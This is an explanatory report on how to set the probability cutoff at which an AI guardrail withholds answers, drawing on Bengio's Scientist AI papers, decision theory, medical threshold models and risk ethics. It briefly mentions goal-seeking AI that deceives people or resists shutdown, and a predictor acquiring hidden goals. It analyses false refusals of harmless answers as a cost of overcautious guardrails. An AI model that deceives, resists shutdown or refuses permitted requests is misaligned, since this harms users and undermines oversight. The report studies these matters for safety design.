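# Setting the harm-probability cutoff at which an AI withholds an answer

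## What the cutoff is and what it decides

AI systems that answer questions can give people information that helps them do serious harm. Developers therefore add a guardrail, a component that checks each answer before the user sees it and either releases or withholds it. Some guardrails sort answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. In another design, the system estimates how likely an answer is to lead to a specified disaster, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the estimate reaches a fixed number, called the cutoff.

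Almost any useful fact about chemistry, biology or computer security has a tiny chance of helping an attacker, so a cutoff of zero would block nearly everything in those fields. A cutoff of 100% would block only answers that were certain to cause harm. Whoever sets the cutoff between these extremes has to decide how much risk of harm to accept in return for useful answers.

### The Scientist AI proposal

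The question became concrete when Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would only predict, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They trace the gravest dangers of advanced AI to agency. A system that pursues goals may come to deceive people or resist shutdown, because both would help it with almost any goal. One part of Scientist AI would instead generate theories that explain the available data. A second part would weigh those theories by plausibility and estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares such a system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

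A system without goals can still give a dangerous answer to a person who has them. The first misuse that Bengio and his co-authors mention is using Scientist AI to design a bioweapon. Testing the system before release does not remove the problem, because such tests are spot checks, as Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, and users will find situations that the testers never tried. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal therefore has the system estimate the risk of each answer and withhold any answer whose estimated risk "exceeds a predefined threshold".

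When Bengio and colleagues set out this rule, they give no number for the cutoff and no method for choosing one. They write elsewhere that the decision to allow an action would be "based on our risk tolerances", without saying whose tolerances or how to measure them. The closest they come to guidance is saying that the guardrail should apply a more conservative cutoff if the system can give only a range for the probability of harm. A designer would still need a starting value to adjust. Bengio's essay for general readers, *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, also mentions a "predetermined risk threshold" without giving a value.

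Scientist AI is unfinished, so there is no cutoff to look up. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to develop the idea. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. The more modest short-term plan is to adapt existing language models to serve as guardrails and accept weaker assurances about their estimates.

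### One question, step by step

Some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used both to protect and to harm. Suppose a user asks why one strain of an animal virus spreads more easily between mammals than a related strain. A public-health laboratory might want the answer to decide which outbreaks to watch, and someone hoping to start an outbreak might want it too.

The request goes to the predictor, which produces a candidate answer that the user does not yet see. The guardrail then queries the predictor about a harm event that the designers wrote down beforehand, which here might be an attack with a pathogen, by this user or someone the user helps, that kills at least 1,000 people. Bengio told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in a May 2026 interview that one neural network can do both jobs, because only the question changes.

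The attack could happen even if the system withholds the answer, so the guardrail estimates its probability twice, once with the answer released and once with it withheld. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in its formal rule. In this example, where all the figures are invented, the estimates are two in a million if the answer is released and one in a million if it is withheld. The difference, one in a million, is the added harm probability. The guardrail releases the answer if the cutoff is one in 100,000 but withholds it if the cutoff is one in ten million. When the answer is withheld, the user gets a notice that no answer is available, or perhaps a safer substitute.

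A vague safety rule also tends to make the guardrail withhold more answers. A phrase such as "someone the user helps" has several reasonable readings. In the 2025 proposal, the system generates the plausible readings, then estimates the probability that the answer violates at least one of them. This estimate tends to be higher when the rule has more readings.

Bengio's example in the interview is a user who asks how to build a bomb. The estimated probability of harm is high, so the guardrail rejects the question. The virus question is harder because nearly everyone who asks it means well. Its estimate depends on the share of askers who intend harm (the base rate) and on how much the answer adds to what those people could find elsewhere.

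The 2026 mathematical safety case addresses the danger that the predictor itself acquires hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate human misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the things the case does not cover. A guardrail can still apply the rule to the virus question, but the proof gives no assurance that the guardrail's estimate is right.

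### Four outcomes and two errors

Each decision ends in one of four ways, depending on what the answer would in fact have led to.

| | The answer would contribute to serious harm | The answer would do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail releases it** | Missed hazard | Correct release |
| **Guardrail withholds it** | Correct withholding | False refusal |

Nobody can fill in this table from a system's logs. A correct withholding and a false refusal look the same there, because nobody sees what the user would have done with the answer. A missed hazard may go unnoticed for years, and investigators may never trace it to the answer.

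A guardrail can miss a hazard even when it is working as intended. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, it releases answers whose estimated probability of harm is just below that figure. If the estimates are right, about one in 100,000 of those answers leads to the harm event, a risk that whoever set the cutoff accepted in advance.

Lowering the cutoff can only add to the set of withheld answers, because any answer withheld at a higher cutoff is also withheld at a lower one. Unless the estimates separate harmful from harmless answers perfectly, the additions will include some of each. Suppose ten of 10,000 questions about viruses have answers that would contribute to serious harm. A high cutoff might withhold five of those ten answers, along with 50 harmless ones. A lower cutoff might withhold nine, along with 900 harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff would then block four more harmful answers and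 850 more harmless ones. Changing the cutoff can't reduce both the harmful answers given and the harmless answers withheld, though better estimates could.

The errors persist because a guardrail can use only the request and its context, while the harm depends on what a person does afterwards. There is also a mathematical limit, which applies even to rules that don't involve probabilities. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. If no algorithm can, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Zero errors of both kinds therefore can't be guaranteed for every rule, though a guard may still be able to enforce particular rules exactly.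 The theorem doesn't measure how often real users would meet a false refusal.

False refusals can do harm. If the public-health laboratory cannot get its answer, it may monitor the wrong outbreak. The 2026 rule is based on the assumption that withholding is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

### What the number measures

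A probability cutoff must specify the harm it applies to and the size of that harm. Risk analysts separate the likelihood of an event from its severity, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths both average out to a thousandth of a death. One system might use several cutoffs, with a different probability for each kind of disaster.

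AI developers seldom state limits as probabilities of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safety measures begin, as a stand-in for risk. Aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing.

That aviation figure also has a unit of exposure, the flight-hour. For an AI system, the unit could be one answer or one year of operation, and a risk that is small per answer can be large over a year. If a system releases ten million answers in a year and each adds one in a million to the probability of the harm event, it would cause an average of ten harm events a year. With the event from the virus example, that is at least 10,000 deaths. The actual total would be lower because most answers would carry far less risk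 than the cutoff allows, but we can't tell how much lower from the cutoff alone.

Confusing the risk from a single answer with the risk to the whole world can produce absurd numbers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. He was talking about whether the industry's present methods will keep AI under control, which is a single risk to the whole world. As a cutoff for single answers, 1% would be extremely loose, because a hundred independent answers, each with a 1% chance of disaster, would carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

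This arithmetic assumes that the estimates are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, which anyone can check within a year or two. Checking an estimate of one in a million takes many millions of comparable answers and some way to find out what people did with them. If the system's estimates are ten times too low, a nominal cutoff of one in a million lets through answers that carry a risk of one in 100,000. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that gave every virus question the same estimate, equal to the true average for all such questions, would be calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

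The treatment of uncertainty also changes the estimate. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well. Under one, the answer adds no risk of harm, and under the other it adds a risk of two in a million. The 2025 proposal averages the two, which gives one in a million. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, sought an upper bound on the probability of harm, derived from cautious but still plausible theories. Using the more cautious theory here gives two in a million. With a cutoff of 1.5 in a million, the first method releases the answer and the second withholds it. The cautious method produces more false refusals, and the first open problem Bengio lists is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

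The 2026 version of the rule expresses increases in risk on another scale, log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of one in a million has log-odds of about −13.82, and two in a million about −13.12, a rise of 0.69. Going from 1% to 2% takes the log-odds from −4.60 to −3.89, a rise of 0.70. Doubling a small probability therefore raises the log-odds by almost the same amount wherever it starts, although going from 1% to 2% adds ten thousand times as much probability as going from one to two in a million. Readers need to know the starting probability to work out how much harm a log-odds cutoff permits.

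### Facts and value judgements

Evidence could in principle resolve disagreements about how likely an answer is to lead to an attack, because that is a factual question, however hard it is to investigate. But evidence can't determine how much added probability to accept. As Bengio said in the interview, "that threshold is a normative choice; it is something that society decides".

The choice of harm event is also a value judgement. Bengio and colleagues hold that humans should decide whether it covers only deaths or also, say, economic ruin. Other choices involve both statistical method and value judgement. For example, the choice between averaging over theories and going by the worst plausible one affects how many false refusals people put up with for extra protection. The same is true of the choice of safety margin for an uncertain estimate.

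Scientist AI is attractive because it keeps the harm estimate separate from the cutoff. A developer who fears blame for missed hazards could otherwise inflate the estimates without changing the cutoff. Users would then see more refusals, and the cutoff would no longer show how much risk of harm the developer accepts. A predictor with no stake in the consequences is supposed to report the same probability however it will be used, so a developer who wants more caution has to lower the cutoff, which others can dispute.

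It is less clear who gets to argue about the cutoff. In the 2026 paper, the designer specifies the harm event and sets the limit on risk from the whole deployment. In the interview, Bengio assigns the choice to society, and in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* he suggests a democratic process as one way to define harm. None of this explains how a society would agree on a figure such as one in a million and pass it to an engineer. Whoever sets a cutoff will have to state the number and explain where it came from, whether it should be stricter for larger disasters, how many harmless answers people should lose for each hazard stopped, and who had the authority to choose.

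## Decision theory: how to read the accepted harm from a cutoff

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A designer can use it to derive a cutoff from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a false refusal loses an amount B, which is what the answer would have been worth, and a missed hazard loses a much larger amount L. Let p be the probability that the answer would contribute to serious harm. If the guardrail releases the answer, the expected loss is pL. If it withholds the answer, the expected loss is (1−p)B, because a refusal loses something only when the answer would have been harmless. Withholding is the better choice when pL is at least (1−p)B, which rearranges to:

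p ≥ B/(B+L)

The right-hand side is the cutoff. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the cutoff is 1/100, or 1%.

### The same rule in banking, pattern recognition and medicine

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula for the cutoff, in which correct decisions can also carry losses. The numerator is the extra loss from withholding a harmless answer rather than releasing it. The denominator is that amount plus the extra loss from releasing a harmful answer rather than withholding it. When correct decisions carry no loss, the cutoff is B/(B+L), where B is the loss from withholding a harmless answer and L is the loss from releasing a harmful one.

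One of Elkan's examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is at least about 2%. The right cutoff falls as the possible loss grows, so the bank will sometimes be right to refuse a payment that is almost certainly legitimate.

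Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A designer might count the user's benefit, B, both as a gain from releasing the answer and as a loss from withholding it. Counting B twice roughly doubles the cutoff when L is much larger than B.

Chow published a similar rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. The system declines whenever its probability of error is above a limit, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out a version in which every rejection has the same fixed loss. A guardrail with this fixed loss would lose B on every withheld answer, harmful or not, and its cutoff would be B/L instead of B/(B+L). At a cutoff of one in a million, the two formulas differ by about one part in a million, so a designer can use either.

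Doctors face the same choice when they can't be sure that a patient is ill. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1+benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy patient loses. Withholding an answer corresponds to treating the patient, since both help if the danger is real and do damage if it isn't.

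In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of running a test, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. A guardrail could likewise ask about the user's purpose or send the request to a human reviewer before deciding. Suppose B is $10, L is $10 million and a perfect check costs $1. The check is worth making if the probability of harm is between one in ten million and 90%. Without it, the guardrail would have to withhold every answer with a probability of harm above about one in a million. Real checks make mistakes, which narrows the range where checking is worthwhile.

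The medical version also shows why the guardrail should use the added harm probability as p. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but has a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take the drug. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Withholding an answer also prevents only some attacks. If it prevents one in ten, a cutoff on the total probability of an attack has to be ten times higher than the equivalent cutoff on the added probability.

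### From the cutoff back to the costs

A cutoff t is the best choice only if L/B equals (1−t)/t, so the cutoff implies how many false refusals count as much as one missed hazard. The number is 9 at a cutoff of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999,999 at one in a million. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means the doctor has a threshold of 10% and in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

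This exchange rate is the largest number of harmless answers that the guardrail will withhold to prevent one harm. It applies to answers right at the cutoff. Among answers with higher estimated probabilities of harm, the guardrail withholds fewer harmless ones for each harmful one.

Developers can commit to an exchange rate without meaning to. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which maximise accuracy, implicitly use a cutoff of 50%. This cutoff gives a missed hazard the same weight as a false refusal. Developers also commonly choose the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which is the share of harmful cases caught plus the share of harmless cases passed, minus one. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, relate this practice to the cost formula. With calibrated estimates, maximising the index amounts to setting the cutoff equal to the base rate.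 If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the developer accepts up to 999 false refusals to stop one hazard, regardless of whether that hazard is a stolen password or an epidemic.

A cutoff of one in a million makes the guardrail act as if a disaster were as bad as 999,999 refusals. Someone who picks that cutoff because it sounds safe hasn't necessarily decided on that ratio, but critics can still ask them to defend it. The cutoff gives only the ratio, so it fits a refusal that costs $10 and a disaster that costs $10 million as well as it fits a $10,000 refusal and a $10 billion disaster.

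### Comparing guardrails by net benefit

Once a designer has settled on an exchange rate, it can serve to compare guardrails. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for doing this with medical predictions in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They score each prediction model by its net benefit, which for a guardrail would be:

net benefit = (harmful answers withheld − harmless answers withheld × t/(1−t)) / number of questions

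The factor t/(1−t) is the reciprocal of the exchange rate. At a cutoff of 1%, each false refusal subtracts 1/99 of a prevented harm from the net benefit. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t, so people who disagree about how bad a false refusal is compared with a harm can each read the result at their own t.

In the earlier example of 10,000 virus questions, the higher cutoff withheld five of the ten harmful answers and 50 harmless ones, and the lower cutoff withheld nine harmful answers and 900 harmless ones. The table scores these as two fixed guardrails, alongside a policy of refusing every virus question, at three exchange rates. Each score is the number of harmful answers withheld per 10,000 questions, minus the false refusals weighted by the exchange rate, so releasing every answer scores zero.

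| False refusals worth one missed hazard | High cutoff | Lower cutoff | Refuse every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −90.9 |
| 999 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

At 99 to one, the lower cutoff is slightly worse than having no guardrail, but at 999 to one it is clearly the best option. At 9,999 to one, refusing every virus question narrowly beats both guardrails, because a single missed hazard outweighs nearly all the harmless answers. Vickers and colleagues similarly find, in a hypothetical prostate cancer study, that patients who would want a biopsy at a risk below 2 or 3% do better to have one immediately than to rely on the prediction model.

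Net benefit also reflects errors that don't affect a ranking measure. If a model divided all its risk estimates by ten, it would still rank patients correctly, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would receive an estimate of 4% and might decline a biopsy. A guardrail whose estimates were ten times too low would lose net benefit in the same way.

### One cutoff, disasters of different sizes

The cost formula requires a lower cutoff when L is larger, so a fixed cutoff accepts more expected harm from larger disasters. Suppose a system uses a cutoff of one in a million for every harm. If the harm event kills 1,000 people, the riskiest answer that the guardrail releases carries 0.001 expected deaths. If the event kills a million people, that answer carries one expected death, and the cutoff would have to be one in a billion to bring this down to 0.001. Some regulators require a lower probability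 than this proportional adjustment gives, because they consider one large disaster worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths.

The designers also need to know how large the event is likely to be. An event defined as an attack that kills "at least 1,000 people" includes attacks that kill a million, so two answers can be equally likely to lead to such an attack but have very different expected death tolls.

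We can compare these tolerances with the benefit of an answer by putting a money value on a death. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

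A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths is 0.001 expected deaths, or $14,200 at $14.2 million per death. Using one in a million as the cutoff for the 1,000-death event therefore means treating a false refusal as a loss of about $14,200. For the million-death event, the implied loss is $14.2 million per refusal. Few answers are worth that much to the person asking, although an answer that helped a laboratory contain an outbreak could be. If a typical answer is worth $10, the formula gives a cutoff of about one in 1.4 billion for the 1,000-death event, so by this calculation one in a million is more than 1,000 times too lax.

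### Prices for lives, huge losses and uncertain costs

Many people object to putting a price on lives. Elkan notes that costs need not be in money, so a designer could compare false refusals directly with deaths, but that still requires an exchange rate. Leaving lives out of the calculation does not remove the trade-off either. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, while continuing to count the costs to industry. In a calculation that counts only those costs, the health benefits have an effective value of zero.

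The benefits of AI are harder to value than the deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that few regulators had derived their risk limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Maritime regulators were an exception: they calculated aviation's benefit per death it causes, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. A fixed cutoff also treats the loss of a hint for a school essay as equal to the loss of a clue to a vaccine.

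A different problem arises when L is so large that even a tiny probability of harm outweighs any ordinary benefit. At $14.2 million per death, the loss of eight billion lives is about $114 quadrillion. For a $10 answer, the formula then sets the cutoff at about one in 11 quadrillion. No one could check an estimate that small, and a cautious guardrail would have to withhold almost everything.

One response is to cap L, but then deaths beyond the cap count for nothing. Another is to ignore probabilities below some floor. That fails when a system gives millions of answers just under the floor, because together they may pose a real danger. A better response is to count both the disasters an answer might cause and those it might prevent. The virus answer might raise the probability of a pandemic by one in ten billion through misuse and lower it by two in ten billion by helping a laboratory. Releasing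 it would then be the safer choice, however bad a pandemic would be. But this approach requires estimating two tiny probabilities instead of one, and a guardrail that checks only for attacks by users would never estimate the second.

Even for smaller disasters, B and L are uncertain. The expected-cost rule uses their averages, and rare extreme cases can dominate the average for L. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 10% chance of killing a million. The average is 100,900 deaths, so the cutoff should be about 100 times stricter than one based on the most likely death toll. An error in the 10% estimate changes the cutoff by almost the same factor.

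The probability p is also uncertain. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that probabilities are hardly ever known outside textbooks, so treating them as known in a real decision is a simplification. Errors in the estimates also weaken the mathematical case for a single cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate cutoffs for different classes did better on satellite and aerial images. Those errors concerned types of land, so the result is only suggestive for AI guardrails, but it is a reason to consider different cutoffs for subjects such as biology and computer security, where the estimates may be wrong in different ways.

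Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with how serious and irreversible the harm is. The designer should apply this margin only once. If one team inflates the probability tenfold, another inflates the loss tenfold and a third divides the resulting cutoff by ten, the rule becomes 1,000 times stricter, though no one may have intended that. Decision curves show whether one guardrail beats another across all plausible values of B and L. If it does, the designer can choose it without settling those values, but it still needs a cutoff.

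### Risks imposed on other people

The formula has not been popular even with doctors, who know far more about their errors than AI developers do. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They say this is partly because the original model left out what the patient values. In their version, a patient who minds side effects twice as much as other patients needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

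That repair works in medicine because the same patient suffers from both kinds of error and can say which is worse. With an AI guardrail, a false refusal mostly harms the user, while a missed hazard may kill strangers who have never used the system. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes that an analyst first identify who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then look for troubling combinations of those roles. In the virus example, the user benefits, the public is exposed and the developer decides. The developer also earns more revenue by answering more questions. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that people tend to have societal risks like this imposed on them but choose individual risks, such as a fatty diet, more freely.

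Adding up costs and benefits hides who bears the harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They quote another researcher's example of cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but the public may still reject it because it moves the danger onto people outside the car. In one of their own hypothetical cases, total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. A cutoff based only on total deaths would treat that outcome the same as one in which the same number of deaths were spread evenly across the population.

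Some philosophers conclude that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would require a cutoff of zero. It would also rule out driving, which puts strangers in some danger just as answering questions about viruses does. A more workable version allows others to override the right if the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits the person exposed. For example, someone who accepts danger from other people's cars can drive too. Under this version, an AI could impose a risk on people who never use it only if they still gain from it, perhaps through better medicines, and that gain outweighs their own share of the risk, even if users benefit greatly.

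Defenders of the cost formula can reply that people who hold this view must still choose a number, because eight billion people cannot each consent and any cutoff above zero exposes them to some risk. The two approaches can also be combined. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that numerical risk limits draw mainly on maximising overall welfare, but they point out that regulators can include other principles. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A designer could use the cost formula to propose a cutoff and then lower it wherever one group would bear too much of the risk.

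Precautionary positions hold that when a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability reliably, the developer should withhold the answer until there is good evidence that it is safe. The usual objection is that refusing has dangers too, as the public-health laboratory's case showed, so precaution counts against both answering and refusing. The precautionary argument is most persuasive when the possible harms are unequal, for example when an answer would help an attacker make a pathogen more contagious and a refusal would delay a researcher by a few days.

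The fairness test also depends on how many answers the system gives. In the million-death example, accepting one expected death per answer, spread evenly over the world's population, gives each person about a one-in-eight-billion chance of dying from that answer. Almost anyone would accept that risk for a small benefit, but the same people face it again with each new answer, so their total risk grows with the number of answers.

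## Limits on one answer and limits on the whole deployment

Two papers from Bengio's group turn the cutoff into formal rules. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, published in final form in 2025, sets a limit for each decision. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a separate limit for the whole deployment.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Many theories fit the same data. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. Each member estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. If the committee averages the estimates, the members who are wrong may outweigh the one who is right. If it acts on the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, but one eccentric member can block every action. The Bayesian oracle paper therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories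 that are plausible enough.

The guardrail works in four steps:

1. It gives each theory a weight, which depends on how plausible the theory was at the start and how well it has predicted the data since. The weights add up to 1.
2. It ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction β of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It calculates the probability of harm under each theory it has kept, and takes the highest figure.
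4. It withholds the answer if that figure is above the cutoff.

(This report uses β for the paper's α because the 2026 paper uses α for something else.) In the invented example below, four theories differ on the virus answer.

| Theory | Weight | Share of the combined weight down to this row | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | zero |
| B | 25% | 26% | one in ten million |
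| C | 4% | 4% | two in a million |
| D | 1% | 1% | one in 1,000 |

Suppose the cutoff is one in a million. If β is 10%, the guardrail keeps only A and B, gets a figure of one in ten million and releases the answer. If β is 2%, it also keeps C and withholds the answer. If β is 0.5%, it keeps D as well, and would withhold the answer even at a cutoff of one in 10,000.

The plain average over all four theories is about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from D. With β at 10%, the method meant to be cautious gives a figure 100 times lower because it drops D, the one alarming theory. The method is reliably more cautious than averaging only when β is small.

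### What the theorem guarantees

Proposition 4.5 in the Bayesian oracle paper says how small β must be. Let P(i\*) be the weight of the true theory before any data arrive, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If β < δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1−δ:

P(H = 1 | Z, τ\*, x) ≤ max P(H = 1 | Z, τᵢ, x), over all theories i that the guardrail keeps

Here H = 1 means that the harm occurs, Z is the data so far, x is the proposed answer and its context, τ\* is the true theory, and τᵢ is theory i. In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the figure the guardrail uses. The guarantee covers all times and answers together, so δ is the chance that it ever fails, however many answers the system gives.

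The proof relies on the fact that, as evidence comes in, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that its weight ever drops below one in 100,000. If β is smaller than that, then with at least 99% probability the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true one.

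Nobody knows P(i\*), so the designer has to guess β. The 2026 paper favours starting weights that fall steeply with the length of a theory's description. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, a true theory that takes 40 bits starts with a weight of about one in a trillion. With δ at 1%, β must then be below one in 100 trillion. At that setting, almost any theory that the data have not ruled out can make the guardrail withhold an answer.

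So β also affects how cautious the guardrail is, and readers can't judge its caution from the cutoff alone. A developer could announce a lenient cutoff but set β so that the guardrail refuses nearly everything, or announce a strict cutoff but set β close to 1, so that the guardrail consults only the most plausible theory. In a simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail's behaviour depended strongly on β. They add that finding the plausible theories is computationally much harder than estimating the weights.

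A small β does protect against mistaking the record of harm for harm itself. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so more data will not favour the right one. If β is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. It can then block an action that would corrupt the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

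The same paper has a version without β for data sampled independently from an unchanging source. After enough observations, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. But the theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic.

Both versions require the true theory to be on the list with a weight above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, argues that this condition assumes much of what the guarantee should deliver. If no theory on the list is right, the bound guarantees nothing. Checking that one is right requires verifying that the system's picture of the world is good enough, which is the original safety problem. The post still calls the theorem a real advance because it shows what a rigorous bound on harm looks like.

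One response is to make the list of theories very long. The 2026 paper allows theories in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific model. But the weights must still add up to 1, so a longer list generally leaves less weight for the true theory, and β must shrink too. With a smaller β, the guarantee still holds, but the AI makes more false refusals.

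### A limit on the increase in risk

The Bayesian oracle rule compares the cutoff with the total probability of harm, including harm that could happen even if the system withheld the answer. In the virus example, the attack had a probability of one in a million without the answer. With an absolute cutoff just below that, the guardrail would withhold everything that user asked for, even something harmless like a soup recipe.

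In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues measure the increase instead. The guardrail withholds an answer if:

log-odds of harm if the system releases it − log-odds of harm if the system withholds it ≥ α

The soup recipe now scores zero, no matter how dangerous the user is. An answer that makes the attack less likely also passes for any α above zero.

Measuring the increase in the probability of harm creates a different problem when several companies offer similar systems. If the user could get the virus answer from a rival, releasing it barely raises that probability, so the guardrail lets it through. The rival's guardrail may let it through for the same reason, and each company can truthfully say that its system made no difference.

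Because a change in log-odds depends only on the ratio between the new and old odds, an answer reaches the cutoff when it multiplies the odds of harm by e^α, whether the risk starts at one in a billion or at 1%. That factor is about 2 for α = 0.69 and 1.01 for α = 0.01. The table gives the approximate added harm probability at which the guardrail starts to withhold answers.

| Probability of harm if the system withholds | α = 0.01 | α = 0.69 |
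|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | one in 100 billion | one in a billion |
| One in a million | one in 100 million | one in a million |
| 1% | one in 10,000 | one in 100 |
| 50% | one in 400 | one in 6 |

The cost formula would use the same added probability in every row, because an extra one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths is equally bad whatever the background risk. A fixed α allows more added risk when the background risk is higher. With α at 0.69, a 1,000-death event and $14.2 million per death, the guardrail implies that a false refusal loses about $14 when the background risk is one in a billion and about $140 million when it is 1%.

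Whether the guardrail withholds an answer also depends on how the harm event is defined. Suppose an answer adds one in a million to the probability of an attack. If the harm event is an attack by this user, with a background risk of one in a million, the log-odds rise by 0.69. If it is an attack by anyone in the world, with a background risk of 1%, the log-odds rise by only 0.0001. At α = 0.01, the guardrail withholds the answer under the narrow definition and releases it under the wide one.

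Ratios have an advantage when the estimates are poor. Suppose the system believes there are a tenth as many attackers as there really are. Both of its probabilities and the difference between them are then about ten times too low, so a rule based on added probability would be about ten times too lenient. The rise in log-odds, however, barely changes.

Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the 2026 paper replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. This can hide an increase in risk. If the floor is one in a million, an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million is measured as causing no increase, although it makes the harm 1,000 times more likely.

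### A separate limit for the whole deployment

Small increases in the odds of harm can add up. If each answer raises the log-odds by another 0.01, about 70 answers double the odds. After 1,000 answers, the probability of a harm event rises from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could combine in this way, and they set a second limit, A_safe. It caps how much higher the log-odds of harm can be with the guarded system running than if the system withheld every answer.

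The paper describes A_safe as a normative choice for the designer. Choosing α is also normative, since it sets how much extra risk one answer may carry, but the paper's only guidance is that α should be conservative enough to allow for errors in the estimates. The paper gives no number for either limit and doesn't derive one from the other. Enforcing α on every answer does not prove that the deployment stays within A_safe, so the paper adds this as an assumption. Someone must check that assumption for each harm event and each way of deploying the system.

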